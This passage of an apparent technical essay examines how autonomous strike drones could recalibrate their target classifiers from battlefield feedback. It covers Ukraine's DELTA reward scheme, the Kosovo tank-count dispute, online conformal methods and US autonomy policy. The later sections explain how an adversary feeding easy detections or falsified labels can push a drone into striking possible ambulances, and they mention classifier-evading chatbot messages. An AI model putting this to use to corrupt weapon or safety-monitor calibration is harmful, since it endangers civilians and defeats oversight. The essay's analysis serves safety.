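The reward scheme gives units a strong reason to report. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister and the man behind the scheme, said in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that 90–95% of fighting units took part. Without a reward, exhausted soldiers would probably upload far fewer videos.

The same reward influences what the units attack and film. At the time of the BBC's report, destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20. Killing a soldier earned 6 points, up from 2, and by the time of the Inquirer's article it earned 12. The eligible activities also change, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has added sniper operations, mobile air-defence crews and army aviation.

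The recorded mix of targets can therefore change even if the enemy's equipment stays the same. Hits on Russian drones rose from 32,000 in 2025 to 408,000 in less than ten months of 2026, though the two counts may not use the same categories. More interceptors and more Russian drones surely explain much of the increase. But if a developer estimated label-shift weights from these records, the weights would reflect Ukraine's priorities as well as Russia's forces.

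One soldier complained to the BBC that units spend too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some attack already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Such a repeat strike can add a second "tank" label for the same vehicle, attached to an image of a wreck. The scheme also gives crews no obvious reason to report that a tank they hit was inflatable, because they could lose 40 points.

To guard against false claims, each submission needs at least two supporting videos, and analysts in Kyiv, who get no points themselves, decide between "hit" and "destroyed". An online video alleged that soldiers upload old or AI-generated footage to DELTA. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* rejects the allegation and notes that the video names no authors. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and not a neutral judge, but an anonymous video is very weak evidence.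 Selection is the more likely problem, because the records are probably fairly reliable about whether a drone hit something but much less representative of everything the classifier saw.

Official totals for the same month can also differ. In September 2026 the ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* put Russian soldiers killed or wounded in August at 30,246. In October its *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* put the August figure at 29,554. The earlier figure may include losses that drones didn't cause, or reviewers may have removed some claims. If reviewers removed claims, some labels changed after a system could already have used them to adjust its threshold.

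UK Defence Journal (2026) warned in August against comparing two Ukrainian counts of downed Russian drones, one based on hits verified in DELTA and the other an estimate by the General Staff. The General Staff claimed 1,835 in one day, and the DELTA figures for August average about 1,900 a day, so the two totals may be quite close. Similar totals are little help with labels, because the two sources could still have identified individual objects differently.

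### The dispute over tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and its aircraft attacked Serbian army vehicles in Kosovo. The number of tanks they hit is still disputed.

| Source | Date | Tanks | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military leaders | June 1999 | about 150 | destroyed, half of an estimated 300 |
| NATO's commander, General Clark | soon afterwards | 110 | first revision |
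| Serbian commander | 16 June 1999 | 13 | lost, by his own account |
| NATO reassessment | September 1999 | 93 | hit, 26 of them beyond repair |
| *Newsweek* | May 2000 | 14 | wrecks that inspectors found |

The reassessment began with 1,955 mission reports from pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) sets out the Air Force's reply to the low counts. Assessors accepted a report only if they had at least one other source, and 45% of accepted strikes had two or more. They left out about 60 more tanks that aircraft had probably hit. The inspectors came weeks or months late, and by then the Serbs had taken away whatever they could repair. *Newsweek* also left out 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air and which the assessors had counted with the tanks.

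Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) adds that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks, and that the assessors rejected nearly half of all mission reports. Its writer, Rebecca Grant, had consulted for the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. The Serbian commander was not neutral either, and he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft.

*Disjointed War*, a RAND study, gives a more sceptical account of the claim that the missing tanks were destroyed and their wrecks removed. The inspectors found no drag marks. According to the study, the Serbs had few heavy transporters, and moving wrecks under air attack would have been risky. Departing units seemed in good order and displayed plenty of undamaged equipment. Yugoslavia's declared holdings fell by only nine tanks over the year, from 1,025 to 1,016, though the study casts doubt on the truthfulness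 of that declaration.

The number of tanks destroyed was probably much closer to the low counts than to 150, but how many others were hit and later repaired is unknown. The air attacks had stopped by the time of the withdrawal, so the Serbs then had about ten days to move damaged vehicles safely, and a repaired tank would still appear in the declared holdings.

Whether a tank was destroyed matters less for a classifier than it did for the generals, because a tank that the Serbs towed away and repaired was still a tank. But the assessment didn't establish very firmly what each target was. It defined a successful strike as one in which an aircraft dropped its weapons on "what appeared to be a valid target", with two sources in support. One source was normally the pilot's report and the other could be video from the same cockpit, so a decoy that fooled the pilot could pass both checks. Wrecks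 supported only 26 of the 93 labels. Twelve of those wrecks were self-propelled guns, so their labels would be wrong if the classifier had a separate class for such guns.

The assessors identified 25 decoys among 1,102 accepted strikes, or about 2%. This is a minimum, because it includes only the decoys they recognised. Haun explains that pilots at medium altitude could hardly tell decoys from real vehicles and often didn't try, since bombs were plentiful and targets were rare. Striking without checking was reasonable in those conditions, but it produced very poor labels.

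A drone filming a vehicle from a few metres away should identify it far more reliably than a pilot at 10,000 feet, so the Kosovo figures probably overstate the error in today's video. They are still a good reason to be cautious about wreckage as evidence. Ukraine can't send inspectors behind Russian lines, and its video may be the only evidence anyone ever gets for most vehicles there.

### Vehicles that nobody checks

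Statisticians call labels selective when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. Similarly, a weapon system produces evidence about the objects it attacks and very little about the rest.

Suppose the drone returns {truck, ambulance} for a real tank. The set misses the true label, the engagement stops and the tank drives away. Nobody films the tank leaving, since no unit earns points for a strike that didn't happen and commanders want their surveillance drones to look for the next target, so the method receives no label for this miss. Now suppose the drone returns {tank} for a truck and destroys the truck. If the fire leaves little to see, the crew may log a tank in good faith, and the record then wrongly shows that the set contained the true label.

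The measured miss rate can be too high or too low. In an invented example, a drone forms 1,000 prediction sets and 100 of them omit the true label, matching its 10% target. Most of these misses are one-label sets for inflatable tanks and other objects the classifier was too sure about. Of the 84 misses that led to a strike, 60 involved decoys that the video reviewers also mistook for tanks.

| | Vehicles | Actual misses | Misses on record |
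|---|---|---|---|
| Struck | 600 | 84 | 24 |
| Not struck | 400 | 16 | none |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 24 |

With perfect video of every strike, the unit would measure a miss rate of 84/600, or 14%. Adaptive conformal inference would then make the sets larger than the target requires, so selection alone would make the drone too cautious in this example. Because some of the labels it really has are wrong, the unit instead measures 24/600, or 4%. The method then makes the sets smaller, although the true miss rate was already at the limit, and this dangerously increases the number of strikes without an operator.

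Labels are hardest to obtain for ambulances. The drone stops whenever "ambulance" is in the prediction set, so a correctly recognised ambulance leaves no strike record. A strike record carries the label "ambulance" only if the drone has attacked one and the unit reports a possible violation of the law of war, which gives the crew a strong incentive to write "truck" instead. The separate ambulance threshold proposed earlier depends on these labels, and strike video cannot provide enough of them.

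A unit could get labels for spared vehicles by choosing some at random and sending a second drone to follow each one until its identity was clear, for example when it reached a hospital or a firing position. Commanders would lose surveillance time, and they already complain about how long ordinary damage assessment takes.

The table compares the sources as evidence of what an object was. The delays for damage assessment and wreckage come from the American exercises and Kosovo. The other entries are judgements based on the cases above.

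| Source | Delay | What it leaves out | Usual error | Who can deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's decision | seconds | objects engaged on a one-label set | repeats the classifier's mistake | the enemy, with a good decoy |
| Video from the weapon | none while the link holds | spared objects and jammed weapons | picture ends before the result | the enemy, with decoys and jamming; the unit, with a wrong clip |
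| Video from a second drone | minutes, plus an unknown time for review | spared objects and unfilmed strikes | damage visible, identity often unclear | the enemy, with a decoy that burns; the unit, with a wrong or duplicate claim |
| Battle damage assessment | hours to days | most spared objects and many struck ones | sources share the same view of the target | the enemy, with decoys and by moving equipment |
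| Wreckage | weeks to months, or never | spared, repaired and removed vehicles, and enemy-held ground | few errors about a wreck that is still there | the enemy, by removing or planting wrecks |

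## Online calibration with late, missing or selective labels

Adaptive conformal inference needs a feedback label after every round. Some newer methods accept labels that arrive late or only occasionally, and one works without labels for any of its own predictions. Each relies instead on an assumption about which labels are missing and why. Strike records violate most of these assumptions, because a vehicle's chance of getting a label depends on what it was and on whether the drone attacked it.

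### Labels that arrive late

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study the mildest case, in which every label arrives after the same delay. The result of round t corrects the level used τ rounds later:

level for round t + τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With τ = 1 this is the ordinary update. With τ = 5, round 6 takes its level from round 1 and round 11 from round 6, while round 7 follows round 2. The rule therefore runs five separate sequences in turn, and the ordinary proof applies to each. If they all start at α₁, adding the results gives

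|M/T − α| ≤ τ(max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ)/(γT),

where M is again the number of misses in T rounds. The delay multiplies the old bound. If labels come 100 rounds late and γ is 0.05, the largest gap rises from 19/T to 1,900/T, because each of the 100 sequences can build up its own excess of misses.

A single shared threshold has a much better worst case. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) adjusts the threshold directly and applies each correction when its label arrives, whichever round the label came from. For scores between 0 and 1, a step size η and a longest delay of d rounds, the gap is at most 1/(ηT) + (d+1)/T, or about 120/T in the same example.

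But a shared threshold can overreact when many labels arrive together. Suppose a fleet has 100 engagements a night and learns all the results the next morning. The threshold is 0.72, new decoys that score 0.98 make up 24 of the 100 vehicles, and the rest score below 0.72. At a step size of 0.05, the first morning's labels raise the threshold to 1.42, so every set on the second night contains all four labels. The threshold then falls to 0.92, and on the third night the fleet misses all 24 decoys again. At a step size of 0.005, the threshold rises by 0.07 a night and covers the decoys on the fifth night, after 96 misses. Separate sequences avoid the swing, but each gets only one label a night.

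El Halabi and Brandt tested their version on simulated forecast errors with a 90% target. When the errors were independent, delay made no difference. When each error resembled the last, the effect of delay depended on how it compared with the time over which the errors' correlation falls to about 37%. Labels that arrived well within that time allowed narrower intervals. Once the delay exceeded it, the intervals were no longer narrower, and the best step size was usually close to the smallest one tested. Their theory suggests the opposite, because the step size that minimises their bound grows with the amount of change during the delay. A developer should therefore test step sizes on recorded data instead of relying on the formula.

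They also changed the errors abruptly and counted the rounds until coverage over the last 100 rounds was back at 89%.

| Change | Delay 1 | Delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 | Delay 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error moves by 2 standard deviations | 101 | 158 | 154 | 150 | 143 |
| Average error moves by 4 standard deviations | 102 | 131 | 128 | 119 | 114 |
| Spread of errors doubles | 136 | 162 | 165 | 195 | 223 |
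| Spread of errors grows eightfold | 132 | 165 | 133 | 155 | 143 |

Longer delays generally made the drop in coverage deeper, but they didn't always make it last longer. The table makes long delays look somewhat less harmful than they are, because a burst of misses stays in a 100-round average for about 100 rounds however quickly the method reacts, and because the researchers chose the best step size for each delay after seeing the results.

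A long-range camera over a road could meet this model's assumption if every vehicle later passes a checkpoint where someone identifies it. A strike drone can't meet it, because many of its labels never arrive.

### Too few people or drones to follow every case

Identifying a spared vehicle may require a second drone to follow it for an hour, and a unit has only a few drones. Wang and Simeone account for such limits by assuming that the user can follow at most K undecided cases at once, and they select those cases at random.

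1. If the prediction set contains every label or none, the result is certain without a label, and the method updates the threshold at once.
2. Otherwise, the software draws at random how long to follow the vehicle, which may be not at all. If a drone is free, it starts following.
3. The drone stops when it has identified the vehicle or the time runs out.
4. When a label arrives after d rounds, the method divides the usual correction by the probability of following a vehicle for at least d rounds.

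The division makes up for the vehicles nobody followed. If the software follows one vehicle in 50, each label it obtains counts 50 times.

A higher probability of following each vehicle produces more labels, but it also means that all K drones are busy more often, so some planned labels are lost. When delays can follow any pattern up to a known maximum, Wang and Simeone show that the best plan under their bound is to follow each vehicle to the end with one fixed probability p and ignore the rest. With five drones, delays of up to 100 rounds and 10,000 rounds in total, their formula gives a p of just under 1%, which keeps only about one of the five drones in use on average. At a step size of 0.05, the expected miss rate is then within about eight percentage points of the target, compared with 1.2 points if the unit could follow every vehicle.

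Those eight points assume a step size too large to use in practice. A single miss on a label with a weight of about 105 would raise the threshold by 4.7, and every prediction set would then include all possible labels for nearly 900 rounds. A smaller step avoids this but loosens the bound.

The method did considerably better in tests than expected from this arithmetic. In one test, a network marked tumours in 2,151 medical images, with a target of missing 10% of each tumour's pixels on average. Labels arrived after 32 rounds on average and 150 at most. A simple rule that always follows the K most recent cases failed with K = 1 or 2 and reached the target only with K = 8 or more. The random method approached the target faster as K grew, and with K = 32 its outlines were as small as those of a method that followed every case. With K = 8, it stayed close to the target at average delays from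 8 to 128 rounds.

The version behind those results assumes that delays are independent. In war, jamming or an offensive would slow all the labels for days. When Wang and Simeone simulated long runs of similar delays in an image test with four places and a 2% target, that version's error approached twice the target, while the fixed-probability version's error stayed close to the target.

This method is one of the few that could produce labels for vehicles a drone has spared. A surveillance unit with a handful of drones could use it if following a vehicle for the maximum time always reveals what it was. That assumption fails when, for example, a truck drives into a barn and stays there.

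### Labels that arrive at random

If a label either comes at once or never comes, a simpler rule is enough. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed it for robots that learn from a person who corrects them only some of the time. Let pₜ be the probability that round t gets a label. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + (γ/pₜ)(α − errₜ) if the label arrives, and αₜ₊₁ = αₜ if it doesn't.

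A label that had a 1-in-20 chance of arriving gets a weight of 20, so the average correction per round is the same as with full feedback.

The individual corrections are much larger. At p = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, γ/p is 0.1, so one observed miss lowers αₜ by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and one observed covered round raises it by 0.01. From 0.1, the first miss lowers αₜ to 0.01 and a second lowers it to −0.08, where the set contains every label. Nine observed covered rounds then bring αₜ back to 0.01. At one label in 20 rounds, this takes about 180 rounds, during which the drone can't engage anything.

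When p never changes, dividing by it does nothing except enlarge the step. The example above is exactly the ordinary method run on the labelled rounds alone with a step size of 0.1. The division matters when some conditions get more labels than others. Suppose half the vehicles come by day, when reviewers label 50% of them, and half by night, when they label 5%. If the sets miss 8% by day and 30% by night, the record looks like this:

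| | Vehicles | Misses | Labels | Misses among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 500 | 40 | 250 | 20 |
| Night | 500 | 150 | 25 | 7.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 275 | 27.5 |

The recorded miss rate is 10%, so the plain update would leave the threshold unchanged, although the true rate is 19%. Counting each day label twice and each night label 20 times gives 40 + 150 = 190 misses in 1,000, which matches the true rate, so the method widens the sets.

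For a smallest labelling probability p, the guarantee is

|M/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ/p)/(γT).

With the numbers above, the bound is 200/T, hardly worse than the 181/T for full feedback. Zhao and colleagues state the bound for the miss rate itself, but their proof averages over which labels arrive, so chance adds to the gap in a single deployment. By the standard variance formula, at p = 0.05 and a miss rate near 10%, this chance variation has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.3 points after 10,000.

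Missing labels also make the prediction sets larger. Zhao and colleagues predicted Amazon's share price with intervals that should contain it 90% of the time, and revealed the true price in only some rounds.

| Rounds with a label | Coverage | Average width | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.4% | 18.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 89.6% | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 90.3% | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| 10%, with a tenth of the step size | 87.6% | 16.9 | 6.8 |

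Losing half the labels had almost no effect. With one label in ten, the method still met its target, but the intervals were more than twice as wide and misses came in longer runs. A smaller step size γ fixed both problems but lowered coverage by 2.7 percentage points, which suggests that a user with few labels should reduce γ roughly in proportion to p.

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) adds prior knowledge about where scores tend to fall. It uses mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that takes its steps on a transformed scale. This scale is mostly the threshold's expected coverage, plus a small term that keeps the steps finite. The same correction therefore moves the threshold less where scores are crowded than where they are sparse, because a small move among crowded scores changes coverage a lot. The expected miss rate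 still approaches the target for any sequence, even if the prior knowledge is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested this by locating devices in three buildings from wireless signal strength. The position model had 1,000 training examples for the first building, 2,000 for the second and 8,000 for the third, and labels arrived 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. Over 2,400 rounds, the miss rate converged to its 10% target, and the total quantile loss was lower than with Zhao and colleagues' update. An alternative method that used the same prior knowledge but had no coverage guarantee ended with a miss rate above the target.

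All of this requires that, for a given image, the probability of getting a label does not depend on what the object really is. It may depend on the image, the hour or the prediction set. Choosing frames at random for a human to check meets this condition, as long as the human can then identify the object, but taking labels from video of successful strikes does not.

### Labels that arrive only when the set was right

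Sometimes a user can identify the true label only if it is in the prediction set. If it isn't, the method learns only that the set missed it. Researchers call this semi-bandit feedback.

If no label comes back, the set missed it, so errₜ is available in every round and the ordinary adaptive update still works, but the score of the missed label stays unknown. If a decoy scores 0.98 and the threshold is 0.72, the user learns only that the threshold should have been higher, and can't tell whether 0.75 would have been enough. After a covered round, the user knows how every lower threshold would have done. It therefore makes sense to start with very large sets, so that nearly every label is revealed, and tighten them gradually.

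*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) summarises two methods of this kind. The one by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2025) assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution and has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Yang, Kim and Park (2026) drop that assumption and add a bound on coverage. They treat each possible threshold as an option with a loss. At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.19 for a covered round and 0.91 for a miss, plus a penalty for large sets. If the method's total regret after T rounds is Reg, its miss rate is at most α + Reg/T, plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. Low regret therefore implies coverage under this loss, which it does not under the quantile loss.

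A mine-clearing robot could meet the assumption. It lists the types of mine an object might be, and engineers test for each one. If none fits, they know the list was wrong even if they can't identify the object.

For a strike drone, a missing confirmation doesn't reliably indicate a miss, because the link may have failed or nobody may have reviewed the video. Suppose the unit confirms only half of the correct sets, and the software counts every unconfirmed set as a miss unless it is a full set, which contains every label and so can't miss. Any other set then has at least a 50% chance of being recorded as a miss, so the recorded miss rate can settle at 10% only if at least 80% of the sets are full. The drone would stop most of its engagements because confirmations were missing. That failure is at least safe, unlike ignoring the unconfirmed rounds.

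### No feedback on any prediction

Skalse and colleagues consider the hardest version of the problem, in which the software either returns a prediction set or requests the true label in each round, but never both. It therefore never receives the label needed to check a set it has issued. Their example is a chatbot safety monitor that either classifies a message or passes it to a person. A drone that either acts alone or passes the decision to its operator would have the same limitation.

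The OCPQ algorithm starts with a fixed list M of possible thresholds. A threshold m admits every label whose softmax output is within m of the highest output, so m = 0 admits only the best guess and m = 1 admits every label. The user sets a parameter β, which acts as the coverage target. The algorithm keeps a running score for each threshold. For a deployment of T rounds, each round works as follows.

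1. With probability ε = 1/T^(1/3), ask for the label and return no set.
2. After asking, work out the reward R that each threshold would have earned. It is 1 − m(1−β) if that threshold's set would have contained the label, and 0 otherwise. Add 1 − (1−R)/ε to the threshold's running score.
3. In all other rounds, pick a threshold at random, giving each a weight of e^(η × running score) with η = √(ln|M|)/T^(2/3), and return its set. Add 1 to every running score, which leaves the weights in the same proportions.

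The reward is high when the set covers the label and slightly lower when the threshold is loose. Suppose β = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5 covers everything except the inflatable tanks, which make up 24% of all images and have outputs of 0.97 for "tank" and 0.02 for "decoy". Its average reward is 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.72 per round. A threshold of 0.95 also admits "decoy" on those images and has an average reward of 0.905, so the algorithm gradually gives it more weight. As long as the decoys stay this common, {tank, decoy} remains the usual set for such images, without the alternation that adaptive conformal inference shows. The change is slow, though. With 32 thresholds and T = 8,000, the weight of 0.5 relative to 0.95 takes about 800 rounds to halve.

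The expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln|M|) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where every question counts as a miss. With 32 thresholds, the numerator is 4.72.

| Rounds | Share of rounds spent asking | Shortfall below β | Guaranteed coverage at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5% | 0.24 | 66% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.05 | 85% |

The guarantee holds for any sequence fixed in advance. It covers an enemy who knows the classifier and the algorithm when he plans his decoys, but not one who changes the plan in response to what the drone does. The bound for ordinary adaptive conformal inference covers both cases.

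The update that divides by p would also work here, although Skalse and colleagues don't make this comparison. The software can choose its set before it draws the random number, and when it asks, it can check whether that set would have been right. At p = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the expected miss rate of the sets is then within 2.5 points of the target after 8,000 rounds. The software also has to ask in 5% of rounds. OCPQ has a much looser coverage bound, but it also controls regret, so it can't meet the target by switching between full and empty sets. Skalse and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3) in this setting.

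They tested OCPQ on image classifiers whose test data differed from their training data. Networks trained on clean handwritten digits classified digits from another dataset and corrupted versions of the originals. Networks trained on small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes classified corrupted photographs. Across six thresholds and values of β from 0 to 1, with ten runs at each setting, coverage was always above both the theoretical bound and the accuracy of the network alone. It was often higher than necessary, which made the sets too large. An adaptive version estimates past coverage from the questions and adjusts β at increasing intervals. For example, if the target is 90% and estimated coverage so far is 94%, it sets β to 0.86. This version came closer to the target, especially on the harder datasets.

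Their comparison with full feedback used text instead of images. A classifier sorted chatbot messages into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary messages and 59.1% on messages rewritten to evade it. On 6,404 rewritten messages, with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ achieved 72.1% coverage with an average of 2.99 labels per set, whereas the formula guarantees only about 48%. With eight thresholds, coverage was 77.6%, but the sets averaged 5.75 labels. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, achieved the same coverage with smaller sets. Skalse and colleagues call the gap surprisingly small, given that OCPQ received labels for only about 5% of the messages.

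The four-class drone would meet the model's assumptions only if it also referred a random share of its one-label sets to the operator and the operator identified those objects correctly.

### What selective labels do to the ordinary update

In a strike record, the outcome itself affects whether a label exists. Suppose that covered rounds get a label half the time and misses one time in ten, and that the software runs the ordinary update on whatever labels it has. The proof still works for the labelled rounds, so the miss rate in the log approaches 10%. If m is the true miss rate, then

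0.1m / (0.1m + 0.5(1−m)) = 0.1,

which gives m = 0.05/0.14, or about 36%.

| | Rounds | Chance of a label | Labels in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 643 | 50% | 321 |
| Missed | 357 | 10% | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | | 357 |

The log shows 36 misses among 357 labels, about the intended 10%, while the drone misses more than a third of the vehicles it sees. More logged data won't reveal the problem. The update caused it by narrowing the prediction sets until the miss rate in the log reached 10%.

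The size of the error depends only on how many times as often covered rounds get a label as misses do. Multiplying the odds of a miss in the log by that ratio gives the true odds, so in the example, odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9.

| Covered rounds get a label | True miss rate when the log shows 10% |
|---|---|
| half as often as misses | 5% |
| equally often | 10% |
| twice as often | 18% |
| five times as often | 36% |
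| ten times as often | 53% |

The first row shows the harmless case, in which the prediction sets are larger than necessary. This could happen if units investigate complaints more thoroughly than successes.

Dividing by p doesn't correct the selection bias if the only p available is an overall average. Here 35.7% of rounds have a label, and dividing every correction by 0.357 scales misses and covered rounds equally, so the miss rate in the log stays at 10%. The right weights would be 2 for a covered round and 10 for a miss, but calculating the weight for a miss requires knowing how many misses never got a label, which the log doesn't record.

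The log alone isn't enough to determine the true miss rate, even in principle. If covered rounds and misses get labels at the rates above and the true miss rate is 36%, 1,000 rounds produce about 36 recorded misses and 321 recorded successes. The counts are about the same if the true miss rate is 10% and every round has a 35.7% chance of a label, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases.

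Using a separate p for each kind of image doesn't help when the chance of getting a label also depends on what the object really is. Suppose there are 100 identical images of tanks, half of them real and half inflatable decoys. A real tank explodes when hit, and reviewers confirm 60% of those. A decoy leaves a scrap of rubber, and they identify 10%. The record then contains 30 tanks and five decoys, an average labeling rate of 35%. Weighting all 35 labels by 1/0.35 gives an estimate of 86% real tanks, although the true share is 50%. Zhao and colleagues assume in their proof that there is no such dependence.

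A user who can put a limit on the imbalance can allow for it. If covered rounds are at most five times as likely to get a label as misses, a target miss rate of 2.2% in the log keeps the true miss rate at or below 10%, though the sets will be much larger. The user also needs evidence for the limit of five, which they can get by picking some rounds at random and identifying every object in them. A unit that can do this should use the random sample for the updates as well. Fifty randomly chosen labels from the thousand rounds above would estimate the miss rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, while the estimate from the 357 labels in the log is off by 26 points.

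### Labels that an opponent has altered

All the methods so far assume that a label is correct when it arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026), also by Wang, Zecchin and Simeone and cited by Skalse and colleagues, studies coverage reports that an adversary may have altered.

If C of the T reports are wrong, the true miss rate differs from the recorded one by at most C/T. The software should ignore reports about full and empty sets, whose results are certain anyway. The recorded rate then still approaches α, and the true rate ends up within C/T of α. An enemy who makes misses look like successes in 5% of all rounds can therefore raise the true miss rate from 10% to 15%.

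Good decoys distort calibration more because they can keep most misses out of the record. If every miss involves a decoy and reviewers mistake 70% of the missed decoys for real tanks, only 30% of misses are recorded. The update then settles where the recorded miss rate, 0.3m, equals the target of 0.1, which puts the true miss rate m at about 33%.

An enemy can disable the weapon by falsifying reports so that correct prediction sets look like misses. If the enemy can do this to 20% of the incomplete sets, the recorded miss rate can fall to 10% only if at least half of all sets are full.

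When labels are rare, each false one also has a larger effect on the estimated miss rate. With labels in 5% of rounds, a thousand rounds yield about 50 labels, each with a weight of 20. An intruder who alters two reports changes the estimate by four percentage points.

A guarantee against such an opponent needs a limit on how many reports he can alter. Assuming a limit might be reasonable for ground sensors that confirm each other's detections by radio, if the enemy can forge only a few messages before the operators notice. There is no comparable limit on how many decoys will fool a reviewer. A unit could estimate the share of decoys that fool reviewers only by checking some vehicles again with better evidence, such as close-up images from a second drone or thermal images that show whether an engine is warm.

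### Random checks on a surveillance feed

A surveillance feed with random human checks comes closest to meeting the assumptions of these methods. The software forms a prediction set for each vehicle, then decides at random whether a person will check that vehicle, and stores the probability it used. Nobody has to attack the vehicle to find out what it was, the check doesn't replace the prediction, and the reviewer can watch later footage from closer range. Because the software picks vehicles at random, those that a strike drone would have spared are as likely to be labeled as the others.

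The probability of labelling an image can vary from image to image, which helps with rare classes. Suppose the feed produces 2,000 vehicle images a day, 100 of which show ambulances. The classifier gives "ambulance" an output of at least 0.05 on 300 images, and 80 of these show real ambulances. The other 20 ambulances are among the remaining 1,700 images.

| Images | Chance of a check | Checks | Ambulances found | Weight of each label |
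|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with some sign of an ambulance | 50% | 150 | 40 | 2 |
| 1,700 others | 5% | 85 | 1 | 20 |

These 235 checks a day find 41 ambulances. The same number spread evenly over all vehicles would find about 12. But the sets are most likely to miss the 20 ambulances among the other images, and on average only one of those a day gets a label. Because that label has a weight of 20, the estimate for ambulances will vary widely for weeks. A unit that cares most about these misses should raise the 5% checking rate.

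Reviewers also won't identify everything. If they give up on a vehicle because it is blurred or under a net, its label is missing for a reason related to what it was, and the selection problem returns on a smaller scale. Counting such cases as misses is the cautious solution. If they make up 3% of the checks, the true miss rate settles between 7% and 10%, which is only slightly conservative. If they make up 20%, the recorded rate can't fall to 10% unless at least half of the sets are full.

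The checks also calibrate the threshold only for the camera they cover. A surveillance drone looks down from a distance through a good lens, while an attack drone approaches low with a cheap one, so the same truck may get quite different scores from the two. The threshold from the surveillance feed would be valid for the attack drone only if both ran the same model on similar images. Otherwise the unit would have to run the attack drone's classifier on footage from that drone's camera, for instance from flights that pass over vehicles without attacking, and check a random share of those vehicles.

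## Letting a fielded weapon change its own threshold

A unit with good feedback labels must still decide whether its weapons may use them to change their own thresholds. Testers approve a drone with a particular threshold, say 0.72, but an online method starts changing it when the first labels arrive, so a month later the drone may be flying with a threshold that nobody tested.

Freezing the threshold doesn't preserve the 10% miss rate that the testers accepted either. In the earlier snow example, the miss rate reached 26% by midwinter even though the software hadn't changed. An online method adjusts the threshold to keep the miss rate at 10%.

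The first argument against updating is that it makes accountability harder. Two drones from the same crate can treat the same image differently if they have received different feedback. After a wrongful strike, investigators would need the exact threshold the drone was using at the time, which they could recover only if the software had logged it.

A more serious problem is that an enemy who influences the feedback also influences the threshold, even if every label is correct. Suppose the drone uses adaptive conformal inference with α = 0.1, a step size of 0.005 and the 19 calibration scores from the first section. The enemy parks ordinary trucks in plain view, the drone identifies each one, and the unit confirms each identification. Each confirmation raises αₜ by 0.0005. The table shows how this affects the two ambiguous images from the first section.

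| Easy detections in a row | αₜ | Threshold | Tank-or-decoy image | Truck-or-ambulance image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.72 | {tank, decoy} | {truck, ambulance} |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.63 | {tank} | {truck} |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.54 | {tank} | {truck} |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.46 | empty | {truck} |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.39 | empty | {truck} |
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.33 | empty | empty |

The long-run guarantee allows everything in this example. At first, the label set includes "ambulance", so the drone doesn't strike. After 100 easy detections, the same picture leads to a strike. After 200, the drone would have to miss 12 such ambulances, and the unit would have to learn of every miss, before the label returned to the set. If crews logged the burnt-out ambulances as trucks, αₜ would keep rising.

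A separate ambulance threshold would resist this attack, because confirmed trucks wouldn't move it.

### US policy

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The January 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and news searches up to early December found no report of a new text. The quotations here therefore come from the 2023 version.

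The directive requires monitoring to identify "when changes to the system design or operational environment require additional T&E" (test and evaluation). A change in the weather or in enemy tactics can therefore require retesting, much as a software change can, even if the weapon's threshold is frozen.

After a weapon's initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation) to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how this requirement applies. A new threshold plausibly counts as such a change, because the drone's refusal to attack possible ambulances is a safety feature and the table shows a threshold that disables it.

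A stricter clause requires additional testing of "each new or revised operating state", again as the director decides. The glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Read literally, that definition could include the threshold, and testers would have to retest the weapon after every label. The drafters more likely meant modes such as searching and attacking.

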